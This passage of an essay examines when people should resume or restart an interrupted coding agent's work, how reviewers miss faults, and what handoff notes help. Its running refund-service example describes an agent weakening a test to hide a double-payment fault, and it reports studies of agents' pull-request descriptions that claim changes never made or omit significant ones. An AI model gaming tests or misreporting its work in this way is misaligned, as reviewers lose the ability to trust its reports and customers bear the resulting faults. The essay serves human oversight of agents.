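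The model is also long out of date. In a newer and larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 changes by agents running on five models, the latest of them Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. They also rejected about a third of a sample of human changes that the projects had accepted. The tasks were much smaller than in the earlier study, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines instead of more than 500, so comparing the two studies can't show whether agents improved. The newer study doesn't give repair times either, so 26 minutes remains the best available figure.

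### When resuming beats restarting

Resuming is the better choice when this is true:

> reading time + repair time + expected cost of missed faults < time to build afresh + expected cost of faults in the new code

The expected harm from a fault is the chance of leaving it in multiplied by the damage it would do. The time the agent has already spent isn't part of this calculation, because nobody can get it back.

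By METR's figures, building from scratch takes 78 minutes and repairing a change that passes the tests takes 26. Taking over the change therefore saves time only if reading the code and any extra risk add less than 52 minutes, or less than 30 if the change fails the tests. If a missed fault takes ten hours to track down later, and inheriting the code makes such a fault 5 percentage points more likely, the extra risk adds an average of 30 minutes. That leaves 22 minutes for reading if the tests pass and none if they fail.

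For the refund service, the risk matters more than the repair time. Suppose that rebuilding the protection from scratch takes 16 hours, repairing the agent's version takes 4, and a crash fault that reaches customers does as much harm as losing 60 hours of work. Someone new to the code who skims it in three hours might have a one-in-three chance of missing the fault, about the rate at which participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment missed faults planted in code they hadn't seen before. Suppose also that tracing one refund through every file takes six hours but cuts that chance to one in ten, and that someone who starts again has a 5% chance of making the same mistake and not noticing.

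| Choice | Reading | Repairing or building | Expected cost of the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0 hours | 16 hours | 3 hours | 19 hours |
| Resume after skimming | 3 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours | 27 hours |
| Resume after tracing a refund | 6 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 16 hours |

On these invented numbers, resuming is the best choice if the successor reads carefully and the worst if they skim. Skimming looks more efficient because everyone can see the three hours it saves, while the problems it causes may not show up for months.

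The table assumes that the change contains a serious fault, but the successor doesn't know whether it does. If only half of such changes contained one, resuming after skimming would take 17 hours on average, slightly less than restarting. In a short-lived prototype, a fault does almost no harm, so almost any usable code is worth keeping.

### When the agent's approach is wrong

These sums hold only if the agent's basic idea is sound, as it is in the refund change, where only the order of the steps is wrong. Suppose instead that the agent had refused any second refund of the same amount to the same customer within a day. A customer who returned two identical shirts separately on the same day would get money back for only one. Tidying the code or fixing failing tests wouldn't help. The successor would have to remove the agent's work and then build the protection anyway, so resuming would take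 longer than restarting, and the time spent reading the details would be wasted.

It therefore makes sense to check the approach first. Suppose the check takes 10 minutes and a detailed reading takes another 10. With METR's 26 minutes of repair, resuming takes 46 minutes, 32 fewer than the 78 needed to start over. If the approach is wrong, the successor loses only the 10 minutes spent on the check. The check is worthwhile unless more than about three quarters of inherited changes take the wrong approach. Changes that fail the tests need 48 minutes of repair, so resuming saves only 10 minutes, and the check is worthwhile unless more than half take the wrong approach.

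The reason the agent stopped gives some indication of which case the successor faces. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened mainly when the agent departed from what they had asked for or went in the wrong direction, so a run that a person halted is probably more likely than average to have the wrong approach. METR's estimates cover changes the agent submitted as finished, so they may be too optimistic for halted runs.

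A run that hit a limit on time or money may leave code that already works. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful runs, between a third and more than half of the agent's steps came after it had first reached a correct solution, and a limit can cut a run short during those later steps. KC and Budathoki found working code at about a third of the stopping points they examined.

Someone who restarts the task can still keep useful parts of the agent's work. Even if its approach was wrong, the agent may have found the right files or written a test that reproduces the double refund.

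### Agents building on agents' code

Much of the research on continuing agents' work uses other agents as the successors, because they cost less than professional developers and can repeat the same task from different starting points. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a method for such studies, called CodeThread, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 real software tasks, deleted the contents of the functions involved, had an agent rewrite them, and kept the rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent running on the same model then attempted each original task twice, once starting from the rewrite and once from the human code.

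The agents succeeded less often on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task collection, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The average loss was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for reorganizing code. When the two attempts had different outcomes, standard measures of the inherited code's length or complexity did not predict which one would fail. Changes the rewrite had made to how the code checked its input or handled errors were a better predictor.

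Such a change could be costly in the refund service. Suppose the human-written version of a function returns an error when it can't reach the stored records, while the agent's version returns a result that means no earlier refund exists. Both pass the tests, because the records are always available during testing. But if someone builds on the agent's version, the service will pay refunds again whenever the database is down. Patel and colleagues could link only about a fifth of the failures on agent code to changes of this kind, so most remain unexplained.

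*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well coding agents build on their own code and on human developers' code. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. When success also required everything from the earlier tasks to work, the rate was 19.6% on the agents' own code, compared with 33.6% on the developers' code.

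Nearly all of that gap came from code that was already broken. In 68% of cases, the agent's own earlier work had left tests failing before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with everything working. In the other cases, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (56.6% and 54.3%). None of the measures of untidy code, such as unnecessary length, predicted when an agent's earlier changes would make the next task fail. The broken code includes unfinished work. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task.

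Agents also repeated their mistakes. One wrote code that split a text into lines and lost the line endings. Its next task needed the same step, so it reused the faulty code and failed again. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version. The programmer in Letovsky and Soloway's study made the same kind of error by copying a misunderstood line from the delete routine.

For code that passes its tests, Patel and colleagues usually found a loss, while Pan and colleagues found none overall. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. For the new task alone, Pan and colleagues' confidence interval includes a loss of 3.8 points, close to the average that Patel and colleagues found for fixing bugs. Pan and colleagues also used small tasks, typically changing 17 lines in one file, whereas the largest loss in the CodeThread experiments was on longer tasks that spanned several files.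 Passing tests is a good sign, but its strength depends on what the tests cover.

Both studies suggest that a successor should worry more about wrong behavior than about ugly code. Untidy code may matter more to people than to agents, because people read more slowly and can hold less in mind, but neither study tested that. The successor should run all the earlier tests before deciding whether to resume. In the refund change, the successor should first restore the test that the agent weakened, which may reveal a third failure. The agents in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't hide a failure this way because they never saw the tests.

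Passing the work to another agent may not get it finished. In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 37 requests from the middle of ongoing projects, along with the earlier conversations and project files. On average, the agents fully completed 4.95% of the requests, and the best model completed 4 of the 37. When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, the average rose only to 8.11%. The agents seldom damaged existing work, but they rarely made the requested change correctly. Each had only half an hour, and some of the tests may have been strict, so the figures are probably lower than a patient user would see.

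### The missing experiment with people

No published experiment appears to have tested people taking over an interrupted agent run. KC and Budathoki had agents continue the work, and so does *Switch-SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can return to unfinished tasks. Patel and colleagues considered having people continue agents' code but left it to future work because they would have needed to recruit too many developers. Borg and colleagues used people but gave them finished code. Balepur and colleagues had students extend their own games, but those students had directed the agent themselves.

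Records from public projects don't establish how well a person can take over an agent's work, partly because people often leave the repairs to the agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared agents' and people's changes after projects had accepted them. The odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, and the agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of those fixes. Some people may have guided the agent closely, but the records can't show how well they understood the code.

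Researchers could test when resuming is worthwhile by stopping agents at set points, randomly assigning professionals to continue the work or start again, and comparing the two groups' times and remaining faults. The 181 stopping points that KC and Budathoki prepared would be convenient tasks because they come from issues that take a person between 15 minutes and four hours.

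## Whether reviewers catch the faults in an agent's work

A person who resumes an agent's work will run into some of its faults without looking for them, when tests fail, the program crashes, or the next step needs something the agent never wrote. An auditor may have only a change that appears to work, and has to notice both what is wrong and what is missing, often without knowing whether there is anything to find. In the refund change, nothing in the code shows that the check on pending refunds is missing. Auditors also rarely learn from their misses, because approving a faulty change feels the same as approving a sound one until something breaks.

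### Faults that nobody mentioned

In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants knew that the code contained faults. But Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, told their 146 participants only that they were looking for ways to improve code review. Of these participants, 105 had at least three years' professional programming experience. Each reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug in it, along with one of two security flaws, randomly assigned to each participant.

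One flaw was an SQL injection. The code inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command, so an attacker could enter part of a command instead of an ID. This is a well-known mistake, and 52 of 80 participants (65%) reported it. The other flaw was that the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. Only 14 of 66 participants (21%) reported that flaw. (The paper's text gives 18%, but its counts work out to 21%.) Both flaws come from failing to check input.

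Just over half of the participants found the ordinary bug. The researchers had excluded people who skimmed the code or wrote no comments, so this rate describes reviewers who made some effort.

Braz and colleagues attribute the difference between the two flaws to how recognizable each attack is. Developers have seen SQL injection in courses and jokes, but they have to work out for themselves what a negative number would do. Paying before recording may be just as recognizable to an engineer who has spent years on payments, but most other people would see two lines in a reasonable order. Participants who reviewed code often, or who said they actively thought about security when programming, were more likely to find the flaw they had been given. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

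### What a warning or a list changes

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the change contained a security flaw, without naming the kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Over both reviews, participants found the SQL injection 81% of the time and the unchecked number 32%, and 60 of the 146 never found the flaw in the code they reviewed.

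Reviewers who found the flaw on the second attempt, after a general warning, usually said they hadn't been thinking about security the first time. Some might have found it on a second look anyway, and the experiment can't rule this out because no group looked twice without a warning. Still, it is plausible that a general warning mainly helps people who already know what to look for.

A warning can also narrow the search. Nobody who had missed the ordinary bug found it in the second review. Eight people who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw, so finding one fault apparently stopped them from looking for another. Someone who discovers that the agent weakened a refund test could easily feel that they have found the problem.

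A checklist is more specific than a warning because it lists where to look or what to ask. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested something similar by having 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The developers did some reviews unaided and began others with comments GPT-4 had written about the code. For a third group of reviews, the researchers gave them comments covering every planted problem and said an AI had produced them.

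Developers who started from GPT-4's comments kept 89% of the problems it raised and looked mostly at the places it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but no more serious ones. Even the complete list saved them no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would write a better review. But the tendency to focus on the places a list mentions comes from the reader, so an incomplete list might still do some harm. For example, a list that mentioned the stray script and the two failing tests could draw attention away from the order of payment and record.

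AI reviewers still produce incomplete lists of defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best system tested found about a third of the known defects. Of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, 78% were useful, but the product found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments were would badly overrate it. The other systems could not run code or use other tools (Gemini Code Assist's workings are undisclosed), so a coding agent with permission to run the refund service might do better.

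### Whether people check AI-written code harder

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before adding them to its main code. Of these practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence before approving a pull request written mainly by an AI. For such changes, 55% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for changes by people. When some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI's change, and 19% said they would block a person's.

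The refund change needs a reviewer to reason through the critical cases. However, these are people's descriptions of their own habits, and experiments provide less evidence that reviewers are stricter with AI-written code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision to some code. Labeling the revision as an AI's or a person's had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

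Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four code snippets, three of which contained planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. Some engineers left no comments even on the snippets with bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one comment. They analyzed the ratings and the number of comments but did not report how many bugs the engineers found.

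The survey and the experiments may not conflict. Butler and colleagues' note described a human author who had used AI as a tool, while Rahman and colleagues asked about changes that an AI had mostly produced. Butler and colleagues also did not check how many participants noticed the note. Rahman and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Tang and others in which 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and did better, when they knew an AI had written the code.

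The Microsoft engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when the label named a principal engineer instead of a beginner. This could matter when an agent's work appears under a person's name. *Who Finishes the Job?* notes that OpenAI's Codex does not sign its commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request, so they carry the developer's account name. A reviewer may rate such code more highly because it carries a senior colleague's name, although that colleague may hardly have read it.

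### The chance of finding every fault

An audit has to find every serious fault, which is much harder than finding most of them. Participants in the planted-fault experiment found 66.9% of the faults in code they had not seen before. If a reader has a 66.9% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, the chance of finding all the faults in a change that contains three is 0.669³, or about 30%. For five faults it is about 13%.

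| Chance of finding each fault | Finding all of three | Finding all of five |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (the unchecked number, without a warning) | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 66.9% (unseen code, one reader) | 30% | 13% |
| 89% (unseen code, two independent readers) | 71% | 56% |

The assumption that the faults are independent is almost certainly wrong, but it isn't obvious whether it makes the estimate too high or too low. Readers differ in skill, which makes it more likely that one person finds everything. If half of readers found each fault 90% of the time and the other half found it 44% of the time, the average would still be about 67%, but the chance of finding all three would rise to 41%. Readers who stop after finding one fault lower that chance. With an average of 66.9% for each fault, the chance of finding all three could be anywhere from about 1% to 66.9%.

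The rate is also an assumption. It comes from people who knew that a short piece of code contained faults. Reviewers without a warning may do much worse, as they did with the unchecked number, but a real auditor can run the code and take a whole afternoon. The 30% therefore illustrates how quickly a respectable rate for single faults becomes a poor rate for whole changes, but it doesn't predict the result of any particular audit.

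The last row of the table assumes that a fault one reader misses is no harder than average for the next reader to catch. Some faults are hard for nearly everyone to catch, so a second reader with the same background will find fewer additional faults than that row shows. A second reader who knows something different, such as how the payment provider behaves, may find more than another generalist would.

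### How much review agents' changes receive

Outside experiments, many changes by agents get no visible human review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of them. For another 22.7%, only AI agents had left reviews. People took part in the remaining 15.9%, so 84.1% had no recorded human review. (*Who Finishes the Job?* cites 61.4% as the share without human review, but that figure covers only the changes that nobody, human or AI, had reviewed on the record.)

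These records are a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code. A change counts as unreviewed if a maintainer studied every line but merged it without comment, and as human-reviewed if the maintainer only skimmed it and wrote "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

Work by people also gets little human review. In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on people's. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test has taken part in the review but may not have judged the code.

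The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and reviewers may have become stricter since. Even so, the reviews in these records fall far short of the demanding standards that Rahman and colleagues' respondents described a year later.

### Descriptions that misstate the change

A reviewer in a hurry is likely to rely on the pull request's description, which the agent usually writes. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for descriptions that didn't match the code. They automatically scored each description on whether it was long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 406 of 23,247 descriptions (1.7%) were badly inconsistent.

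The true share is uncertain. On 600 pull requests that the researchers judged themselves, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made; in 22%, it left out significant changes; and in 19%, it was generic or placeholder text.

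A false claim of this kind is fairly easy to catch, because the reader can look for the described change and see that it is missing. An omission is harder for an auditor to catch, because the auditor has no reason to look for a change the description doesn't mention. For example, a description of the refund change might accurately cover the new identifiers but leave out the weakened test.

Projects accepted 28% of the 406 pull requests with badly inconsistent descriptions and 80% of the others. Most of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 and had only 3% of those accepted, so the gap may not mean that reviewers were catching the problem. Some of the rejected pull requests were perhaps drafts that the agent never finished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Projects accepted about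 62% of the flagged pull requests from the other four agents, and many of these may have contained good code with a bad description.

The score also can't detect the most dangerous kind of false description. "Prevents duplicate refunds" would match the files, size and purpose of the refund change, but a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a duplicate refund, and only someone who understands the code can tell.

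### Fixes after the merge

Another way to judge reviews is to count the faults that people correct later. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents. For each one, the researchers searched the next 30 days for fixes to the same files, then used human annotators and an AI model to decide which fixes corrected a fault that the original change had introduced.

In the period when agents and people could be compared, 74 of 2,012 merged changes by agents (3.68%) needed a confirmed fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 by people (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, as mentioned earlier, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The relative difference is sizeable, but the absolute difference is about one additional fix for every 75 merges.

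That doesn't show that reviewers catch nearly everything, or that there was little to catch, because a fault is counted only if somebody notices it and fixes it within a month. The refund fault appears only after a badly timed crash, and even then the shop may not notice the extra payment. This is one reason the researchers treat their rates as minimums.

A change can still need a fix after a long review. Among agents' changes of similar size in the same project, those with ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Presumably, difficult changes attract more discussion and more attempts but still go wrong more often.

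The original agent made 69.6% of the 263 confirmed fixes, people made 27.4% and other agents made 3%. This seems to contradict *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which found that people did most of the later work on agents' code. The study examined 508 files that agents had created, and people had made 83% of the 1,543 later commits to them up to January 2026.

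The two results mostly describe different work. *Who Finishes the Job?* counts corrections to a particular change within 30 days. Sawada and colleagues count every later edit to a file for at least six months, whatever its purpose. Only 12% of those commits were bug fixes. Another 22% added features, and others reorganized the code, updated documentation or did routine chores. So an agent could make most of the early repairs to its own work while people do most of the later editing.

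Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how researchers identify authors. Sawada and colleagues recognized agents by the account name on each commit, so an agent's work counted as human if a developer committed it under their own name. They left out Codex because its commits don't identify it. Leaving it out doesn't explain the disagreement, because people fixed Codex's changes more often than those of most other agents. Without Codex, the share of fixes from the same agent rises to about 79%.

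People seem to work regularly on files that agents created, though not mainly to repair them. These files received slightly fewer later commits than files that people created. Sawada and colleagues caution that the difference may mean the code was stable, that nobody was using it, or that developers avoided it because they found it hard to understand.

### What passing tests establish

A passing test shows that the code did what the test checks for in the situation the test sets up. Tests are very useful because they can run again after every edit, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But a pass doesn't show how the code behaves in situations that no test sets up, and its value depends on whether the test checks for the right thing.

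Tests that an agent never saw are better evidence that its code works than tests it wrote or edited. Still, one change in METR's trial passed all of the developers' hidden tests even though its core logic was faulty. In the refund change, the agent had access to all 43 tests and altered one.

Because of that edit, the test that checked most directly for double payment now passes whether the service pays once or twice. An auditor who sees only that 41 of 43 tests pass would count this one as evidence that the service works correctly.

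If the test fails after the auditor restores the original requirement, they must find out whether the second call pays the customer again or is a harmless retry that the provider recognizes. If it passes, they know that the service makes one payment call in the ordinary case, but not what happens in a crash.

Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, wouldn't expose the fault either. Any test that processes a normal refund runs both the line that pays it and the line that records it, so coverage could be 100% even with those lines in the wrong order. This fault would justify the caution of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, who were less willing to accept coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

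To get evidence about the crash, the auditor has to write a test that causes one. The test would replace the payment provider with a stand-in that counts payments, stop the service just after it pays, restart it, and send the same refund again. On the agent's code, the stand-in would count two payments and the test would fail. That failure would confirm that the test can detect the fault, so a later pass on the repaired code would be evidence that the repair worked.

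A second test should stop the service after it writes the "pending" record but before it pays, and check that the customer still receives the money exactly once. A fix that only swaps the agent's two steps would pass the first test but fail this one.

Both tests depend on the stand-in behaving like the real provider. If the provider takes several minutes to report a payment, the repaired service might check a pending refund, find no payment, and pay again. The tests would miss this unless the stand-in's author had thought of the delay. The auditor can look for such delays in the provider's documentation, or try a refund in the provider's test system if it has one.

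## What an agent should leave for its successor

An auditor would think to crash the refund service much sooner if the agent had left a note that the code pays a refund before recording it. A team can instruct its agents to leave records like this, which is easier than training everyone to read code more closely. But the record has to contain the right information in a form people will read, and the successor has to know how much of it to believe.

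### What helps programmers return to their own work

Most of the evidence about people comes from programmers returning to code they had been working on. Parnin and Rugaber measured edit lag, the time between returning to the code and making the first edit, and found that even these programmers rarely start editing at once.

*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) reports a survey of 371 programmers about how they suspend and resume tasks. The programmers relied heavily on notes in several media. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers then compared note-taking with two cues, which were displays of recent activity that a tool generated automatically. One cue summarized the activity as a whole and listed the names of parts of the program. The other showed snippets of code in chronological order.

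Developers with either cue completed their tasks at twice the rate of developers with notes alone. The two cues worked about equally well, but developers strongly preferred the chronological snippets. Because the cues differed in both order and content, we can't tell which difference explains the preference.

This is encouraging for takeovers, because an agent's trace already contains the material for either cue. But these developers were resuming their own interrupted tasks, so a snippet could remind them of what they had been thinking, whereas a person taking over from an agent would find the same snippet unfamiliar.

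Parnin and Rugaber, in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*, describe five kinds of memory that programmers use and propose an aid for each.

| Memory | What it holds | How it fails | Proposed aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective | Things to do later | The programmer forgets, or overlooks the reminder | Reminders that appear at the right moment, such as when someone opens a certain file |
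| Attentive | The few things in mind now | The programmer loses track of which places still need changing | A list of places in the code, with the status of each |
| Associative | Links between things met together | The programmer remembers what some code does but not where it is | Extra cues on each open file, such as a thumbnail and the last action taken there |
| Episodic | Past events | The programmer forgets the order of events or where some code came from | A narrative of the work |
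| Conceptual | Ideas learned over time | The programmer hasn't fully formed an idea, or needs to refresh it | Annotations and sketches attached to the code |

A plain diff supports few of these. Developers who review past changes to work out where they left off complain that diffs are unordered, verbose, slow to read and mentally demanding. Diffs also don't record the programmer's intentions. Programmers compensate with notes, which are often incomplete, or with "TODO" comments, which are easy to ignore. Some deliberately leave an error that stops the program from compiling, so that they can't forget the unfinished work.

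*Supporting interrupted programming tasks with memory-based aids* (Parnin, 2014) tested tools based on this account in two experiments. With these tools, developers recalled nearly twice as many past programming events and remembered to carry out nearly twice as many planned actions as with traditional tools. Both results concern memory, so they don't show whether people finished their work sooner or made fewer mistakes.

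Parnin and Rugaber also distinguish between narratives written for oneself and narratives written for others. Those for others take more care and have to relate events in strict order, because their readers may lack the context. Agents should write for such readers, since a supervisor running four agents may lack the context too.

### Four kinds of briefing for another agent

KC and Budathoki tested what a successor needs by changing only the information it received. At each of their 181 stopping points, the successor got the same half-changed code and the original task. In one version it got nothing else, while in the others it also got the raw trace, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields. The researchers told successors to treat this material as evidence to verify.

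A model called Qwen did the interrupted work. The successors were Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral. All three are small models with downloadable weights, and they are well behind the best current models. The researchers measured effort in steps, counting each action by the model and each result it got back.

| Successor | What it received besides the task | Median steps | Solved, all 181 points | Solved, 110 unfinished points |
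|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Code only | 99 | 46.4% | 23.6% |
| | Code and trace | 41 | 52.5% | 27.3% |
| | Code and summary | 53 | 51.4% | 28.2% |
| | Code and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | Code only | 49 | 42.5% | 17.3% |
| | Code and trace | 21 | 49.2% | 23.6% |
| | Code and summary | 33 | 44.2% | 15.5% |
| | Code and structured notes | 39 | 43.6% | 16.4% |
| Devstral | Code only | 175 | 34.3% | 13.6% |
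| | Code and trace | 73 | 49.2% | 24.5% |
| | Code and summary | 123 | 43.6% | 16.4% |
| | Code and structured notes | 125 | 44.8% | 20.9% |

Every kind of briefing saved effort. The trace cut the median number of steps by 57% to 59%, and the notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Even the trace reduced the total text the successor had to process, because it replaced a lot of searching and repeated testing.

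KC and Budathoki also compared each run with the code-only run from the same stopping point. All nine confidence intervals for the saving in steps excluded zero, although for Gemma with structured notes the saving could have been as small as 1%. The savings persisted when they repeated a sample of the takeovers and when other models did the interrupted work. They didn't count the work of writing the notes, and fewer steps don't necessarily mean less time.

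The effect on success was smaller. The trace helped all three successors solve significantly more tasks, but with the notes only Devstral did so. On the 110 unfinished tasks, which most resemble the refund change, each successor left about three quarters unsolved even with the format that worked best for it. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none.

Some of the improvement came from leaving working code alone. At 61 stopping points, the code already solved the task. Devstral broke the solution in 14 of these cases when it had only the code, compared with 1 when it also had a summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summaries.

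Briefings also helped Devstral after a failed test. At 31 stopping points, the agent had seen a test fail and had just made its first edit in response. The files contained that edit but no record of what had failed. Devstral solved 6 of these tasks from the code alone and 12 with either the trace or a summary. Gemma solved 12 from the code alone and 10 with a summary.

KC and Budathoki read some of the runs and found three ways a briefing could fail. A short note might omit an exact test command or a warning the successor needed for its next edit. A successor might trust the earlier agent's interpretation and continue with an approach that didn't work. A successor given the full trace might spend its effort separating failed attempts from useful evidence.

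In one task, only the successor with the trace succeeded. In another, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the earlier agent's uncertainty about its partial fix. In a third, the successors with the trace and the summary both succeeded, but the structured notes left the test status unclear and the successor using them failed.

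### What each format would cost a person

The trace was the best format for most of these agents, but a person would need much longer to read it. The median prompt containing a trace was 87,000 characters long. It would take a person 58 minutes to read, assuming they read it at an ordinary prose speed of 250 words a minute and each word takes up six characters, including the space after it.

The code-only prompt, which mainly contained the task description, had a median length of 7,200 characters and would take about 5 minutes to read. The median was 9,800 characters with a summary and 10,000 with structured notes, so either one added less than 3,000 characters, or about 2 minutes of reading. A tenth of the trace prompts were around 150,000 characters or longer and would take at least 100 minutes to read. The longest would take over five hours.

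People skip long outputs in a trace and search for keywords, which saves time, but code and error messages take longer to read carefully than prose. Reading a typical trace from start to finish could use up all of the 52 minutes that METR's rough figures leave for reading and extra risk when an inherited change passes its tests, and the successor would not yet have opened the code.

Long records are also hard for agents and people in different ways. A model can take in 87,000 characters at once, and the main drawbacks are the expense and the risk of distraction. A person has to remember something from the tenth page while reading the fortieth, and can keep only a few items in mind at once. People also know things that a new agent doesn't. An engineer on the refund team doesn't need an explanation of the payment provider, but may want to know why the agent edited a test.

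Two small experiments suggest that people do better with an organized account than with a raw log. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about parts of real agent runs. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with a diagram of the run and 76% with the agent's normal log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with the diagram and almost 100 seconds with the log.

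Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, compared raw traces with two kinds of explanation.

| What ten developers received | Time to understand the failure | Correct about the root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 8.4 minutes | 42% |
| Trace and an explanation from a general-purpose AI | 5.2 minutes | 68% |
| Structured report with a diagram and recommended fixes | 3.0 minutes | 89% |

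Each developer saw only three failures, one in each format, and the agent had been working on short programming puzzles. In 18 of the 32 failures that Joshi collected, the agent reached its limit on attempts without making progress, so some of the causes may have been easy to state. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for planning failures, with one in its table and 43.8% in its discussion.

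Both experiments tested whether people understood what an agent had done, not whether they could judge its code. A diagram of the refund run might show clearly that the agent wrote the payment call and then the code for the record, but the reader might still not consider that the program could crash. The results support giving people a short, organized account first, with the trace available for checking details. They don't show which notes would help someone finish the work.

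### What belongs in a handoff note

KC and Budathoki's structured notes are a good place to start. A program filled in the fields it could take from the files and logs, including the changed source files, other new files, and the last test command and its result. After the run had stopped, the model used the log to write the other fields, which covered its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence, any failures, remaining uncertainty, how to undo the work and what to do next. A team can therefore get a note even from an agent that stopped without warning.

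The agent should state the goal by copying the original request. If it also restates the goal, it should keep the restatement separate, because the restatement may be narrower. For example, an agent asked to "prevent duplicate refunds" might write "block repeated requests", which sounds similar but leaves out what happens after a crash.

A list of changes is more useful if it includes the reasons for them, because readers often can't work those out from the code. The note should also list the approaches the agent rejected and why, so that someone who restarts the task can avoid a dead end, or reconsider an approach the agent gave up because of a problem that no longer exists. KC and Budathoki's notes had no separate field for rejected approaches.

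For each check, the successor needs the exact command, the result, and whether the agent edited anything afterwards. The note should list the agent's doubts in a separate field so the successor knows where to look first. Doubts also help distinguish work the agent hadn't reached from work it never considered. If the note's next step is to add a check on pending refunds, the successor knows the agent didn't overlook it.

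Side effects are the changes an agent has made outside the code, such as sending an email or altering a shared database. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the refund case. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The agent pays, and another model takes over before the receipt goes out. If the successor starts again, it pays twice, and if it assumes the job is done, nobody gets the receipt. Deng and colleagues point out that a transcript alone doesn't prevent either mistake, because it doesn't specify which effects are final and which duties remain.

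One system built for handoffs lists what is done and what remains before the successor proposes a plan. It then checks the plan against the list, so the successor can't drop a duty by leaving it out. It counts a duty as done only when there is evidence from the live environment, such as a delivery receipt. An audit found that the system had recovered 62 of the 68 duties that involved a lasting change, missing six. A person can make a similar list before reading the agent's suggested next step.

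Instructions for undoing the work have to cover side effects as well as files, because restoring the old code doesn't remove a database table the agent created or recall an email it sent.

### A note for the refund change

Suppose that the agent, besides changing the code, created a table in a database that the team shares for testing, and sent three trial refunds through the provider's test system. A good note might look like this:

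| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent duplicate refunds when the provider's reply gets lost. | The team's request |
| Changes | 240 lines in 6 files, plus one leftover script. An existing test required exactly one payment call per refund and now accepts one or more. | Diff |
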